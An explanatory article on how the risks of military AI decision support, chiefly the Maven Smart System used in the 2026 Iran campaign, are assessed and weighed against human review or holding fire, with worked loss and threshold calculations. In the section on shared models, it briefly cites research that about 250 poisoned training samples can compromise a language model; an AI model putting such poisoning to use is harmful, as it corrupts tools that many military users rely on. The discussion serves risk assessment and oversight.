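# How the risks of military AI are assessed, communicated and weighed against the next best option

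## What decisions does military AI inform, and what does risk mean in them?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence, propose targets, plan supplies, schedule repairs and, in some weapons, to select and attack targets without further human input. Much of this software is AI decision support, which gives information or a recommendation to a person who then decides. A commander considering whether to rely on such a system could instead use the existing human process, make a slower check or take no action, and each of these can also cause harm. Assessing the risk of military AI means estimating how likely each option is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then presenting this to the commander in a usable form.

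Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a targeting decision in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. A system has combined intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians. An analyst picks a high-priority target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The system returns a plan with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm.

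The officer in charge has little time to decide. Accepting the recommendation may kill civilians or destroy something that isn't a military target. A slower check, such as another drone pass or a second analyst's reading of the images, may let the target escape. Holding fire leaves the target free to attack someone later.

### What a decision support system does

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that a decision support system can describe a situation (flag relevant images), predict what comes next (forecast enemy troop movements) or recommend an action (nominate a target). Some systems do all three. If a decision support system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it,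 whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks unless something stops it. The person is a safeguard to the extent that they have the time and information to disagree.

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for spotting objects in drone video. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM, which runs operations in the Middle East) drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now draws on more. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. The user selects one, and the software proposes and ranks the forces that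 could strike it, showing the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects from the same interface. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lets staff ask questions in plain English. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that before such tools, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

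*What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) describes the human process around the software. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, planners write the plan, and operations staff turn it into orders. Maven shortens several of these steps. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has insisted that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Israel National News, *CENTCOM Commander Brad Cooper*).

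A common claim is that about 20 people with Maven do work that once took 2,000. The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Tech Brew has since applied the number to the war in Iran, but the study describes exercises and appeared eighteen months before that war. It also compares efficiency and does not show how often Maven identifies objects correctly.

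The Iran campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. This figure counts targets, though press accounts often report it as strikes, and one target can take several strikes. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the operation "leveraged" Maven to hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

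It is much less clear how many of those targets Maven proposed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that CENTCOM used the language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post*, mentions hundreds of suggested targets. According to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, Caine called the opening attack the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against that target set. Planners may have used Maven in those months too, so the accounts do not necessarily conflict. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026), and the public record supports only the weaker claim that Maven helped human staff plan and carry out attacks on that many targets.

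### Fielding a system, using it, and acting on its advice

Arguments about "using AI in war" tend to run together three decisions that different people make, months or minutes apart, on different information.

Senior officials decide whether to field a system, that is, whether to give it to the forces at all. They need test results from conditions like those the troops will meet, a list of the known ways the system fails, evidence that an enemy cannot easily tamper with it, and the performance of whatever it would replace. Their decision can affect many users. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, within 30 days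 of their release, and that a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements not imposed by statute. They also point out that older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly. If so, a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's, and officials must decide again whether to field each new version.

A commander decides whether to use a fielded system in a given operation. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, advised in 2025 that commanders should set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such a system. To do so, they need to know whether the setting differs from the system's training data, how good the data on this enemy are, and whether the operators understand the system's limits. In a mild example reported by Probasco, soldiers in the 18th Airborne's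 exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. A good test result in clear weather would not have warned a commander of this problem. Commanders also need to know how fast recommendations will arrive and how many people will be available to review them.

The officer with the moving target has to decide whether to act on one recommendation. Average accuracy is a starting point, but the officer also needs to know which sources support this identification, how old the images are, whether the building is on the no-strike list, who is inside now, and how long the target will stay where it is.

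People often use an answer about one of these decisions to settle another. Cooper's assurance about final decisions applies to single recommendations and leaves open whether Maven was ready to field. Stanley has called the way the department has always worked "the most risky course of action", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). That is an argument for adopting new systems, but even if it is right, it gives an officer no reason to trust a particular entry on a target list.

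### The terms

The same vocabulary serves for all of these decisions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm taken together with how bad it would be | A one-in-fifty chance of bombing an empty shed is a smaller risk than a one-in-fifty chance of bombing a full clinic. |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are in place and working | A second analyst reviews every nominated building, and some errors still get past both the software and the analyst. |
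| Exposure | How often and how widely forces use a system, which turns an error rate into a number of errors | One error per hundred nominations means one error a week at 100 nominations a week, and ten at 1,000. |
| Wrong identification (a false positive) | Treating a person or object as a lawful target when it is not | The software labels an irrigation pipe a rocket tube, and the analyst agrees. |
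| Missed threat (a false negative) | Failing to identify a real threat | The software passes over a launcher under netting, which fires on a base that night. |
| Next best option | What the decision-maker would do without the AI system | Four analysts would search the same images by hand overnight. |
| Baseline | The measured performance of the next best option | In trials, those four analysts find 80 of 100 launchers and mislabel five trucks. |

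Reducing wrong identifications usually means missing more threats. Detection software typically gives each object a score, and someone sets the threshold above which it flags the object. Lowering the threshold makes the software flag more launchers but also more irrigation pipes, and raising it does the reverse. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. The two errors also tend to hurt different people, since a wrong identification kills whoever is at the site, while a missed threat harms the troops or civilians whom the launcher attacks.

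Residual risk depends heavily on what "working" means. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". Probasco reports that army leaders hope Maven will allow 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split that load evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. A review that short may catch a listed hospital but is unlikely to reveal that the list is out of date. A commander who assumes the review is fully effective will therefore understate the residual risk.

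Exposure is easy to neglect because error rates sound small. The CENTCOM total averages about 340 targets a day, and Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. Suppose 1% of targets were misidentified, a figure chosen only for illustration. That would be three or four errors a day, and about 130 over the 38 days. CSIS describes the first day's pace as ten times what was possible before Maven. At ten times the volume, a targeting process must cut its error rate by 90% to keep the number of errors the same.

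A baseline exists only where someone has measured it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries cannot tell whether their AI tools make things better or worse if they do not assess the effects of operations that use them.

### Why risk belongs to a system in a particular use

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should not assess, criticise or regulate "military AI" as a single category. It makes the case with examples of software that armed forces use, where a sound objection to one tool may not apply to another. Clearview AI's facial recognition, which the company has offered to Ukraine, raises worries about bias and false matches. Primer's software, which translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Software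 that predicts when equipment needs repair learns least about the worst failures, because these often destroy the platform and its data together. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching the department's own regulations, mainly retrieves documents and writes little, so it avoids many of the errors of chatbots.

According to one of the paper's footnotes, a system that processes intelligence and one that nominates targets can make the same mistake at the same rate, but the significance of the output differs. If software mislabels a truck as a launcher, the result may be one wrong line in a weekly traffic summary, but the same label on a target list may get the driver killed. The likelihood of the error may depend largely on the software and the conditions, but its severity depends on what people do with the output. Wood and colleagues leave out the details of context for reasons of length,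 but they grant that context usually matters more than the system itself in judging whether a use is permissible. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, a person decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, while in automatic mode the same equipment engages it alone.

Defense One reports that the Maven platform now also handles logistics, force readiness, supply chain and budgeting data. Even "the risk of Maven" is therefore too broad a category, because it covers both an error in a spare-parts forecast and an error in a target nomination.

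Assessors have to examine the models and databases that different uses share, as well as each use separately, because a fault in one can make several uses fail together. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 corrupted samples in the training data could compromise a language model, and many tools may rely on one such model. Outdated records, like those that, according to preliminary findings, were to blame for the strike on a school in Minab, can likewise cause errors in every step that relies on them.

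A risk assessment is useful to a commander when it describes a specific use of a system; "Maven is risky" is too vague to inform a decision. An assessor might write, for example, that a model labels vehicles in daytime drone video over open desert, that an analyst checks each label against a second source, and that 400 labels arrive a day. Someone can then measure the error rate for this use and compare it with how four analysts do on the same video without the model.

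## Why compare an AI's risk with the next best option?

A commander can't decide whether to use an AI system from its error rate alone, even a carefully measured one, because refusing the AI can also lead to deaths. A model that wrongly passes two buildings in a hundred may be worth using if the analysts it would replace wrongly pass five, but it is much harder to justify if they make no such errors.

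According to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, people without good evidence about a system may use it too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, losing the benefit it would have brought. Organisations are likely to notice the first mistake more than the second, because a wrong strike is a specific event with identifiable victims, while deaths that a shelved system would have prevented are hard to distinguish from other deaths in war.

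The UK Ministry of Defence asks its project teams to write down the likely impact of "not using the capability" as well as the risks of using it. This question comes from its Five Question Primer, reproduced in *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*, which also asks how a system might fail, whom the failure would affect and which alternatives the team has considered. The accompanying advice is to start with the ethical risks of the activity itself, with or without AI, before looking at what the AI changes. Otherwise a team might blame the AI for all the dangers of an air strike, most of which would exist without it. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, likewise calls for a "balance of risk judgement" between AI and existing technologies.

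This way of thinking is older than current AI. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded that deciding which risks are acceptable means choosing between alternatives, so no single number can express the risk a society accepts. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, gives driving as an example. A driver may risk overtaking a slow car because it saves time, and the same driver may put off a trip home until well after the bars close because waiting is little trouble. Neither choice reveals a fixed level of risk the driver finds acceptable.

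### A worked comparison

Suppose a unit has 100 candidate targets, of which 80 are real threats and 20 are not. (All the numbers here are invented.) AI with a quick human check misses 8 real threats and wrongly approves 2 of the other candidates as targets. A slower review by analysts misses 24 threats, many of which move before the analysts finish, and wrongly approves 1 candidate. Holding fire misses all 80 threats and wrongly approves none.

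The AI makes 10 errors and the human review makes 25, but these totals treat killing the wrong people as no worse than letting a launcher go. Someone has to decide how much worse it is. Let *w* be the number of missed threats that would be as bad as one wrong identification. The loss from each option is then:

loss = missed threats + *w* × wrong identifications

If *w* is 9, the loss is 8 + 18 = 26 for the AI, 24 + 9 = 33 for human review and 80 for holding fire, so the AI's loss is the lowest. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

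| Option | Missed | Wrong | Loss at *w* = 9 | At *w* = 16 | At *w* = 30 | At *w* = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with a quick check | 8 | 2 | 26 | 40 | 68 | 128 |
| Slower human review | 24 | 1 | 33 | 40 | 54 | 84 |
| Holding fire | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The AI catches 16 more threats than human review but makes one more wrong identification. The two options are therefore equally good if one wrong identification is as bad as 16 missed threats, and human review is better if it is worse than that. Human review catches 56 threats that holding fire would miss but makes one wrong identification, so the unit should hold fire if one wrong identification is worse than 56 missed threats.

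Two officers can therefore agree on every test result and still choose differently. Their choices also imply how they weigh the two kinds of error. An officer who accepts these results and still prefers human review is treating one wrong identification as at least as bad as 16 missed threats, unless the officer has a reason the calculation leaves out.

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) recommend checking weights against the trade-offs they imply. The three US Air Force officers divide a decision into listing the alternatives, defining the possible outcomes, estimating their probabilities and valuing them. They would give most of the first three steps to algorithms and leave the valuing to commanders. In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter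 jet. Those points make sinking one carrier without loss exactly as good as sinking two and losing two jets. If one outcome seems clearly better, the points are wrong and the commander should change them. The officers acknowledge that the method works with whatever values people put into it and can't show that those values are right.

The ranking also depends on the test data. In this example, if the AI had wrongly passed three candidates instead of two, its loss at a weight of 9 would have been 35, and human review would have ranked above it. With only 20 harmless candidates in the trial, chance could easily produce one extra error.

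The best option also depends on where the unit uses the system. If each option's error rates stay the same but only 20 of the 100 candidates are real threats, the AI misses 2 and wrongly passes 8, while the analysts miss 6 and wrongly pass 4. When a wrong pass counts 9 times as much as a miss, the losses are 74 for the AI, 42 for human review and 20 for holding fire. The unit should now hold fire because there are many more harmless objects to mistake for threats.

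The weight itself may change with circumstances. The sum counts every missed threat as final, but a unit that misses a launcher today may find it tomorrow, while it can't undo a wrong strike. If half of the missed threats were found again before they did any harm, the losses in the original example would be 22 for the AI, 21 for human review and 40 for holding fire. A unit that can keep watching an area therefore has more reason to take the slower option than one with a single chance to strike.

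### Whether to act on one identification

The same reasoning gives a rule for an officer deciding about one target. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a real threat, *W* the cost of striking a target that isn't one, and *M* the cost of missing one that is. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Striking is better when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

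*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong identification is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for striking is a 0.9 probability that the target is a threat. Suppose the officer puts that probability at 0.8. Striking then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for holding fire. The officer should hold fire, even though the target is four times as likely to be a threat as not. A ratio of 16 to 1 raises the threshold to about 0.94, and 56 to 1 raises it to about 0.98.

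These thresholds apply to each identification separately, so an average above 0.9 does not justify firing on every candidate. In the original example, the AI and its quick check pass 74 candidates, of which 72, or 97%, are real threats. Suppose that 69 of them are practically certain to be real and the other five each have a 60% chance. The unit should hold fire on those five. On average, it would then miss three real threats and avoid the two wrong identifications, which would reduce its loss from 26 to 11. This only works if the stated probabilities are accurate, which someone has to test.

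The formula also assumes that the only alternative to striking is to do nothing, but the probability that justifies a strike depends on the next best option. Suppose the officer could order another drone pass, which would settle the identification but give a real threat a 30% chance of escaping. The expected harm from checking is 0.3 × *p* × *M*, and at 9 to 1 an immediate strike is better than checking only when *p* is above about 0.97. An officer who is 95% sure should therefore strike if no drone is available and order the pass if one is.

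Bystanders raise the threshold as well. If a strike would do harm *C* to people nearby whether or not the identification is right, the officer should strike only when *p* exceeds (*W* + *C*) / (*W* + *M*). With *W* at 9, *M* at 1 and *C* at 0.5, that is 0.95. When *C* is as large as *M*, even certainty about the target doesn't justify the strike. (The laws of war forbid some attacks whatever this arithmetic gives, and limit the weights a commander may use.)

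### Rules for acceptable risk

Safety engineers often use a standing rule instead of making a fresh calculation for each decision. JSP 936 includes one called Globally At Least Equivalent (GALE), which requires the overall risk from a new system to be no greater than the risk from whatever it replaces. For example, if AI takes over planning vehicle routes from people, the Ministry of Defence expects the risk of failure not to increase.

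The rule comes from French railways. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* quotes the French version, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which applies to new guided transport systems such as trains. According to Ridgway's *How Smart Are Our Motorways?* (2020), British railways borrowed the idea from France, and the agency that ran England's motorways borrowed it from the railways.

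GALE still requires weights. In the example, the AI passes at a weight of 9, with a loss of 26 against 33 for human review, but fails at a weight of 20, with a loss of 48 against 44. England's motorway agency also used weights, counting a serious injury as a tenth of a death and a slight injury as a hundredth.

The word "globally" is also a problem because a total can fall while some people become less safe. At a weight of 9, the AI passes GALE even though it doubles the number of wrong identifications, which leaves people at the wrongly identified sites worse off.

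A "smart motorway" with all-lane running is one example. It turns the hard shoulder, the emergency lane at the side, into an ordinary traffic lane and adds variable speed limits and cameras. Highways England's *Smart motorways all lane running generic safety report* (2015) estimated that total risk would fall by about 18%, although the risk from vehicles stopping in a live lane at quiet times would rise. The agency also required that no group of road users, such as motorcyclists, suffer disproportionately.

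Later figures roughly matched the agency's prediction. According to ORR, the UK's road and rail regulator, the agency's successor found lower rates of death and serious injury on smart motorways than on conventional ones between 2016 and 2020, but a higher risk of hitting a stopped vehicle where there was no permanent hard shoulder. The UK government's *Smart motorway safety evidence stocktake and action plan* similarly found that smart motorways were as safe or safer in most ways, but "not in every way." In April 2023 the government nevertheless cancelled plans for new ones because of costs and a lack of public confidence, according to National Highways' *Before vs after safety analysis for all smart motorways*. Ridgway, who had worked on motorway control systems, had argued that bereaved families would not accept that lives saved by speed limits excused a death caused by the loss of the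 hard shoulder. An army that defends its targeting software by citing its total error score should expect the same reaction from the families of people it kills by mistake.

GALE also assumes that the existing system is good enough. Van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, notes that the European rules for changes to railways assume the current situation is safe. That is reasonable for European railways, where serious accidents are rare, but much less so for wartime targeting. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable, and suggests GALE only where they are.

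British safety law has a more demanding rule, under which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Haugen and Rausand describe three bands: risks too high to accept, risks low enough to need no further work, and risks in between, which the people responsible must keep looking for ways to reduce. They may stop when there is a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in the words of a court judgment quoted by HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator. ALARP therefore requires people to look for something better even when a system already poses less risk than its predecessor. In UK military aviation, the Ministry of Defence's *RA1210 Issue 7* requires risks to life to be both ALARP and tolerable. They are tolerable only if people are exposed to them for a defined benefit and in proportion to it.

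ALARP works well when the sacrifice is money, but in targeting the sacrifice may be other people's lives. Suppose a second check would remove one of the AI's two wrong identifications but would take so long that 12 more threats escaped. If a wrong identification has a weight of 9, the check prevents 9 units of harm and adds 12, so the total loss rises from 26 to 29. An older Ministry of Defence definition of ALARP includes "loss of defence capability" in the sacrifice. Since 12 is not grossly disproportionate to 9, the unit would have to add the check and accept more harm overall. But in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on hazardous industrial sites, HSE advises that if a measure moves risk to other people, the added risk should be subtracted from the benefit. By that rule the check has no net benefit and the unit can leave it out. A missed launcher is plainly both a lost capability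 and a danger to somebody, and the answer depends on which way it is counted.

The simplest rule is a fixed ceiling on risk. Haugen and Rausand give the example of a maximum risk to any individual of one in 1,000 a year. They also cite HSE's view that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. One advantage of a ceiling over GALE is that a bad existing system can't lower the standard.

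A fixed ceiling on risk doesn't account for what people gain or lose by staying under it. With a ceiling of one wrong identification per 100 candidates, the AI in the example fails and human review passes, however much weight is given to missed threats. This holds even if the 16 additional threats missed by human review would kill far more people than the AI's one additional wrong identification. Holding fire passes any ceiling on wrong identifications, however strict. Fischhoff objects for a related reason to fixed limits at factory boundaries, which apply equally to a worker who chose cheap housing near the gate and a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the factory arrived.

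Choosing a risk limit is also difficult. PTIL/PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, observes that companies have a business reason to choose weak limits, and that limits generally do little to encourage further improvement. A strict limit may be impossible to verify. Under the European rail rules that van Veen describes, engineers need not further reduce the risk from a potentially catastrophic technical failure if it happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, they would need about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. A limit of one wrong identification per 100 harmless objects is far easier to test. Identifying about 300 such objects without a mistake would be enough, provided that the test conditions resembled those of the war.

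### When the alternative is worse

Critics can fairly object that "better than the alternative" excuses a poor system whenever the alternative is worse. Imagine that an army's human review misses 40 of the 80 threats and wrongly passes 6 other candidates. If each wrong pass counts 9 times as much as a miss, the review's loss is 94. An AI that misses 30 threats and also wrongly passes 6 candidates has a loss of 84, so it satisfies GALE. Yet holding fire would miss all 80 threats and wrongly pass no one, for a loss of only 80, so the army should use neither. The comparison between the AI and human review went wrong because it left out the option of holding fire. Fischhoff and colleagues thought that how the problem was defined, including which options were considered, was the controlling factor in many decisions about acceptable risk.

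Adding the option of holding fire doesn't fully answer the objection. If the AI wrongly passed 5 candidates instead of 6, its loss would be 75, and it would beat both alternatives while still misidentifying a quarter of the harmless objects. The better reply is that people should improve the options before they compare them. Ridgway makes this argument about motorways. The agency compared a smart motorway with an old motorway that had no traffic controls. It could instead have installed the variable speed limits, which made the smart motorway's safety total look good, and kept the hard shoulder closed to traffic. That would have been safer than either. Ridgway suspects that the agency rejected this design because it would not have carried enough traffic. That may have been a good reason, but it was a judgement about congestion, which the safety total didn't measure.

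The comparison has to include improvements to every option. In the original example, holding fire on the five doubtful identifications cut the AI's loss from 26 to 11. Suppose more analysts would cut the threats missed by human review from 24 to 14, and its loss from 33 to 23. The improved human review would have a lower loss than the original AI but a higher loss than the improved AI. Someone could therefore get the answer they wanted by improving only one option.

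Improving the options first also removes a bad incentive. Under GALE alone, an organisation that cuts its analysts makes its human review worse, which makes the AI easier to approve. The cuts don't have this effect if the AI is compared with the review that the organisation could reasonably run.

Improvement takes time, and the existing process keeps making mistakes in the meantime. US officials use a similar argument for fielding AI quickly. If the AI is already better than everything else a unit can do this month, refusing to use it until it is good will cause avoidable deaths. It makes more sense to use it within limits and keep improving it. This fits the British use of "tolerable", which Fischhoff explains as a risk that people accept until a better trade-off becomes available. It differs from approving the system permanently, because someone still has to look for that better trade-off.

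The Ministry of Defence sets some limits that do not depend on comparison. Its directive rules out AI where the problems of assuring it present too much risk, and requires users to safely halt a system that is causing severe harm. These rules protect people from an AI that is harmful but still less bad than a very bad alternative. But halting a system sends its users back to that alternative, so whoever orders the halt has to consider the harm the alternative will do.

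## Which alternative is the fair baseline, and how is it measured?

A comparison with the next best option is only as reliable as the figure used for that option, and whoever picks the figure has a lot of freedom in choosing it. "How people would do it" could mean one analyst alone with a stack of images, the same analyst with software the unit already owns, or a team working through the night.

### Five candidates

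In the earlier example, the AI with a quick human check missed 8 of 80 threats and wrongly identified 2 of 20 harmless candidates as threats. If one wrong identification is as bad as nine missed threats, its loss is 26 (8 + 2 × 9). The table compares it with five alternatives, again using invented numbers.

| Baseline | Missed | Wrong | Loss | The AI with a quick check (loss 26) is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
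| Analysts working unaided, in the same time | 35 | 3 | 62 | much better |
| Analysts with existing software, in the same time | 16 | 1 | 25 | slightly worse |
| Analysts using the AI, with time for a full review | 12 | 1 | 21 | worse |
| A slower human review | 24 | 1 | 33 | better |
| Holding fire | 80 | 0 | 80 | much better |

An official who wanted to buy the AI could truthfully report that it cuts losses by more than half compared with unaided analysts, while a sceptic could truthfully report from the same trial that it does slightly worse than software the unit already has.

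The unaided analyst is rarely the right baseline for a decision, because few units would go back to working that way. The claim that 20 people with Maven match a cell of more than 2,000 has a similar weakness. The larger cell worked in 2003, so the difference in staffing also reflects improvements in computers, networks and sensors since then.

For an official deciding whether to field a system, the fairest baseline is usually analysts with their existing software, after any improvements the unit could reasonably make. A good trial would also test the parts of the new product separately. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Jon Bateman points out that Maven both combines data from many sources and uses AI to interpret them. Much of the time saved could come from combining the data. To find out, an army could give two groups of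 analysts the shared map, one with object detection on and the other with it off. If the group without detection did nearly as well, the army should keep the map and be much less willing to tolerate the detector's mistakes.

The third row of the table, the AI with ten minutes for each target, is easy to forget. Buying the software doesn't oblige anyone to check its output quickly, so using the AI at full speed also has to beat this option. Only a trial of people and software together can measure it, because the result depends on how people use the advice and which errors they catch. Separate scores for the software and the analysts can't predict that.

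For an officer considering a particular target, the most relevant alternatives are a slower review and holding fire. If the target is about to move, letting it go may be the only real alternative.

### The published figures for Maven

The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. According to the Kyiv Independent, the task was identifying a tank, and the drop came in snow. These figures are at least two years old, so they are weak evidence about the software that US forces used in Iran.

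Even as a record of past performance, these figures leave out most of what a commander would need, including how often the system identifies something wrongly. A detector that labelled everything a tank would score 100%. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections for somebody to dismiss. This rate can't be combined with the 60% figure into a single error rate, because the 60% figure counts errors per tank, while false detections are counted per square kilometre.

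The published percentages also don't account for time. Suppose an analyst spends five minutes on each image and every image contains one tank. At 84% accuracy, the analyst finds about ten tanks in an hour. Software with 60% accuracy that processes 1,000 such images in an hour finds 600. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, makes the general point that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. A less accurate detector may be very useful for deciding where analysts should look but still be a poor basis for a strike.

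News reports compare Maven's success rate in snow, 30% or less, with the analysts' 84%, but the 84% is not a figure for snow. Snow hides tanks from people too, and if analysts looking at the same images managed only 25%, Maven would be ahead. Accounts also differ about which conditions lowered Maven's success rate. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) links the drop below 30% to desert terrain, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. But *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate falls elsewhere, which fits the account about snow better.

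Maven's accuracy also changes with the task. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first Maven algorithm was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. That algorithm labelled people, vehicles and types of building in video from one kind of drone. Finding a tank in Ukraine is a different task, so the later 60% figure doesn't show that Maven got worse.

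Newer official figures are mostly about speed. In *National Security Space Programs*, Markham (2026) updated Congress on the part of Maven run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US military. Commands reported that Maven had reduced the time needed to detect objects "by as much as 80 percent in some cases". The testimony also mentioned millions of detections, but not how many were correct. A year earlier, the agency's director said that one targeting cell's timeline fell from hours to minutes in an exercise, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The agency presumably has accuracy figures, because its accreditation scheme, described in MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, includes criteria for the accuracy and reliability of AI models. Manson told Bateman that the public can't judge whether the military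 is moving too fast without concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

### Testing people as hard as the software

A fair trial gives people and software the same objects and the same information, under the conditions in which the unit would work. If the software receives intercepted signals and the analysts see only photographs, the trial mostly measures the value of the signals.

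The trial's time limit should match the alternative it represents. If analysts without AI would have two minutes per target in the field, they should have two minutes in the trial. If the real alternative is an overnight review, they should have the night, and the trial should count every threat that would have moved by morning as missed. A trial overstates human performance if it gives analysts all night but ignores the launchers that got away, or if it tests fresh volunteers in a quiet room. Manson describes one case before Maven in which five people stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot, and the baseline should be a team like that near the end of a shift.

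Trials can also overstate how well software performs, most obviously when the test images resemble its training images. A subtler problem arises when the software is scored against labels that other analysts gave to old images. It then loses marks for being right where those analysts were wrong and gains marks for repeating their mistakes. The surest remedy is an exercise in which the organisers place the objects under the camouflage nets themselves, so that they know the correct answers.

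Every 90 days, members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps test its algorithms and ask whether they need retooling. General Cogbill told a 2024 conference that "we literally have people stand over top of our analysts" while the system labels an object a tank, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. He gave the system a "C". The routine's strengths are that it tests the software with the people who use it and repeats the tests as the algorithms change. The corps would have a baseline if it also gave the same images, without the labels, to a second group of analysts.

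Sometimes nobody has kept the data that a trial would need. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm to hunt submarines, it found that the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Without recordings, engineers have nothing to train the software on, and the navy can't check how many submarines its crews missed.

### More targets at a lower error rate

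Suppose analysts approve 100 targets a day and 4% are wrong, or four errors a day. With AI, the same unit approves 1,000 a day and 2% are wrong, or 20 errors a day. The AI has halved the error rate, but the unit now strikes five times as many wrong sites.

Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the unit would have made the extra 900 strikes without the AI. If it would have struck the same 1,000 targets anyway, at 100 a day for ten days, it would have made 40 errors, so the AI has halved the number of errors. If it would have left the other 900 targets alone, the AI has added 16 errors but also hit 884 more real targets, or about 55 for each extra error. That may be justified if the targets are launchers preparing to fire. But planners tend to strike the most important targets first, so later strikes probably bring less military benefit, even though an error does just as much harm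 to the people living nearby.

The unit could also use the AI and keep striking 100 targets a day, in which case it would make two errors a day. Going from the old process to 1,000 strikes a day combines a better way of identifying targets with a decision to strike many more of them. The lower error rate supports using the AI to identify targets, but the decision to strike more of them has to be justified by what the extra strikes achieve.

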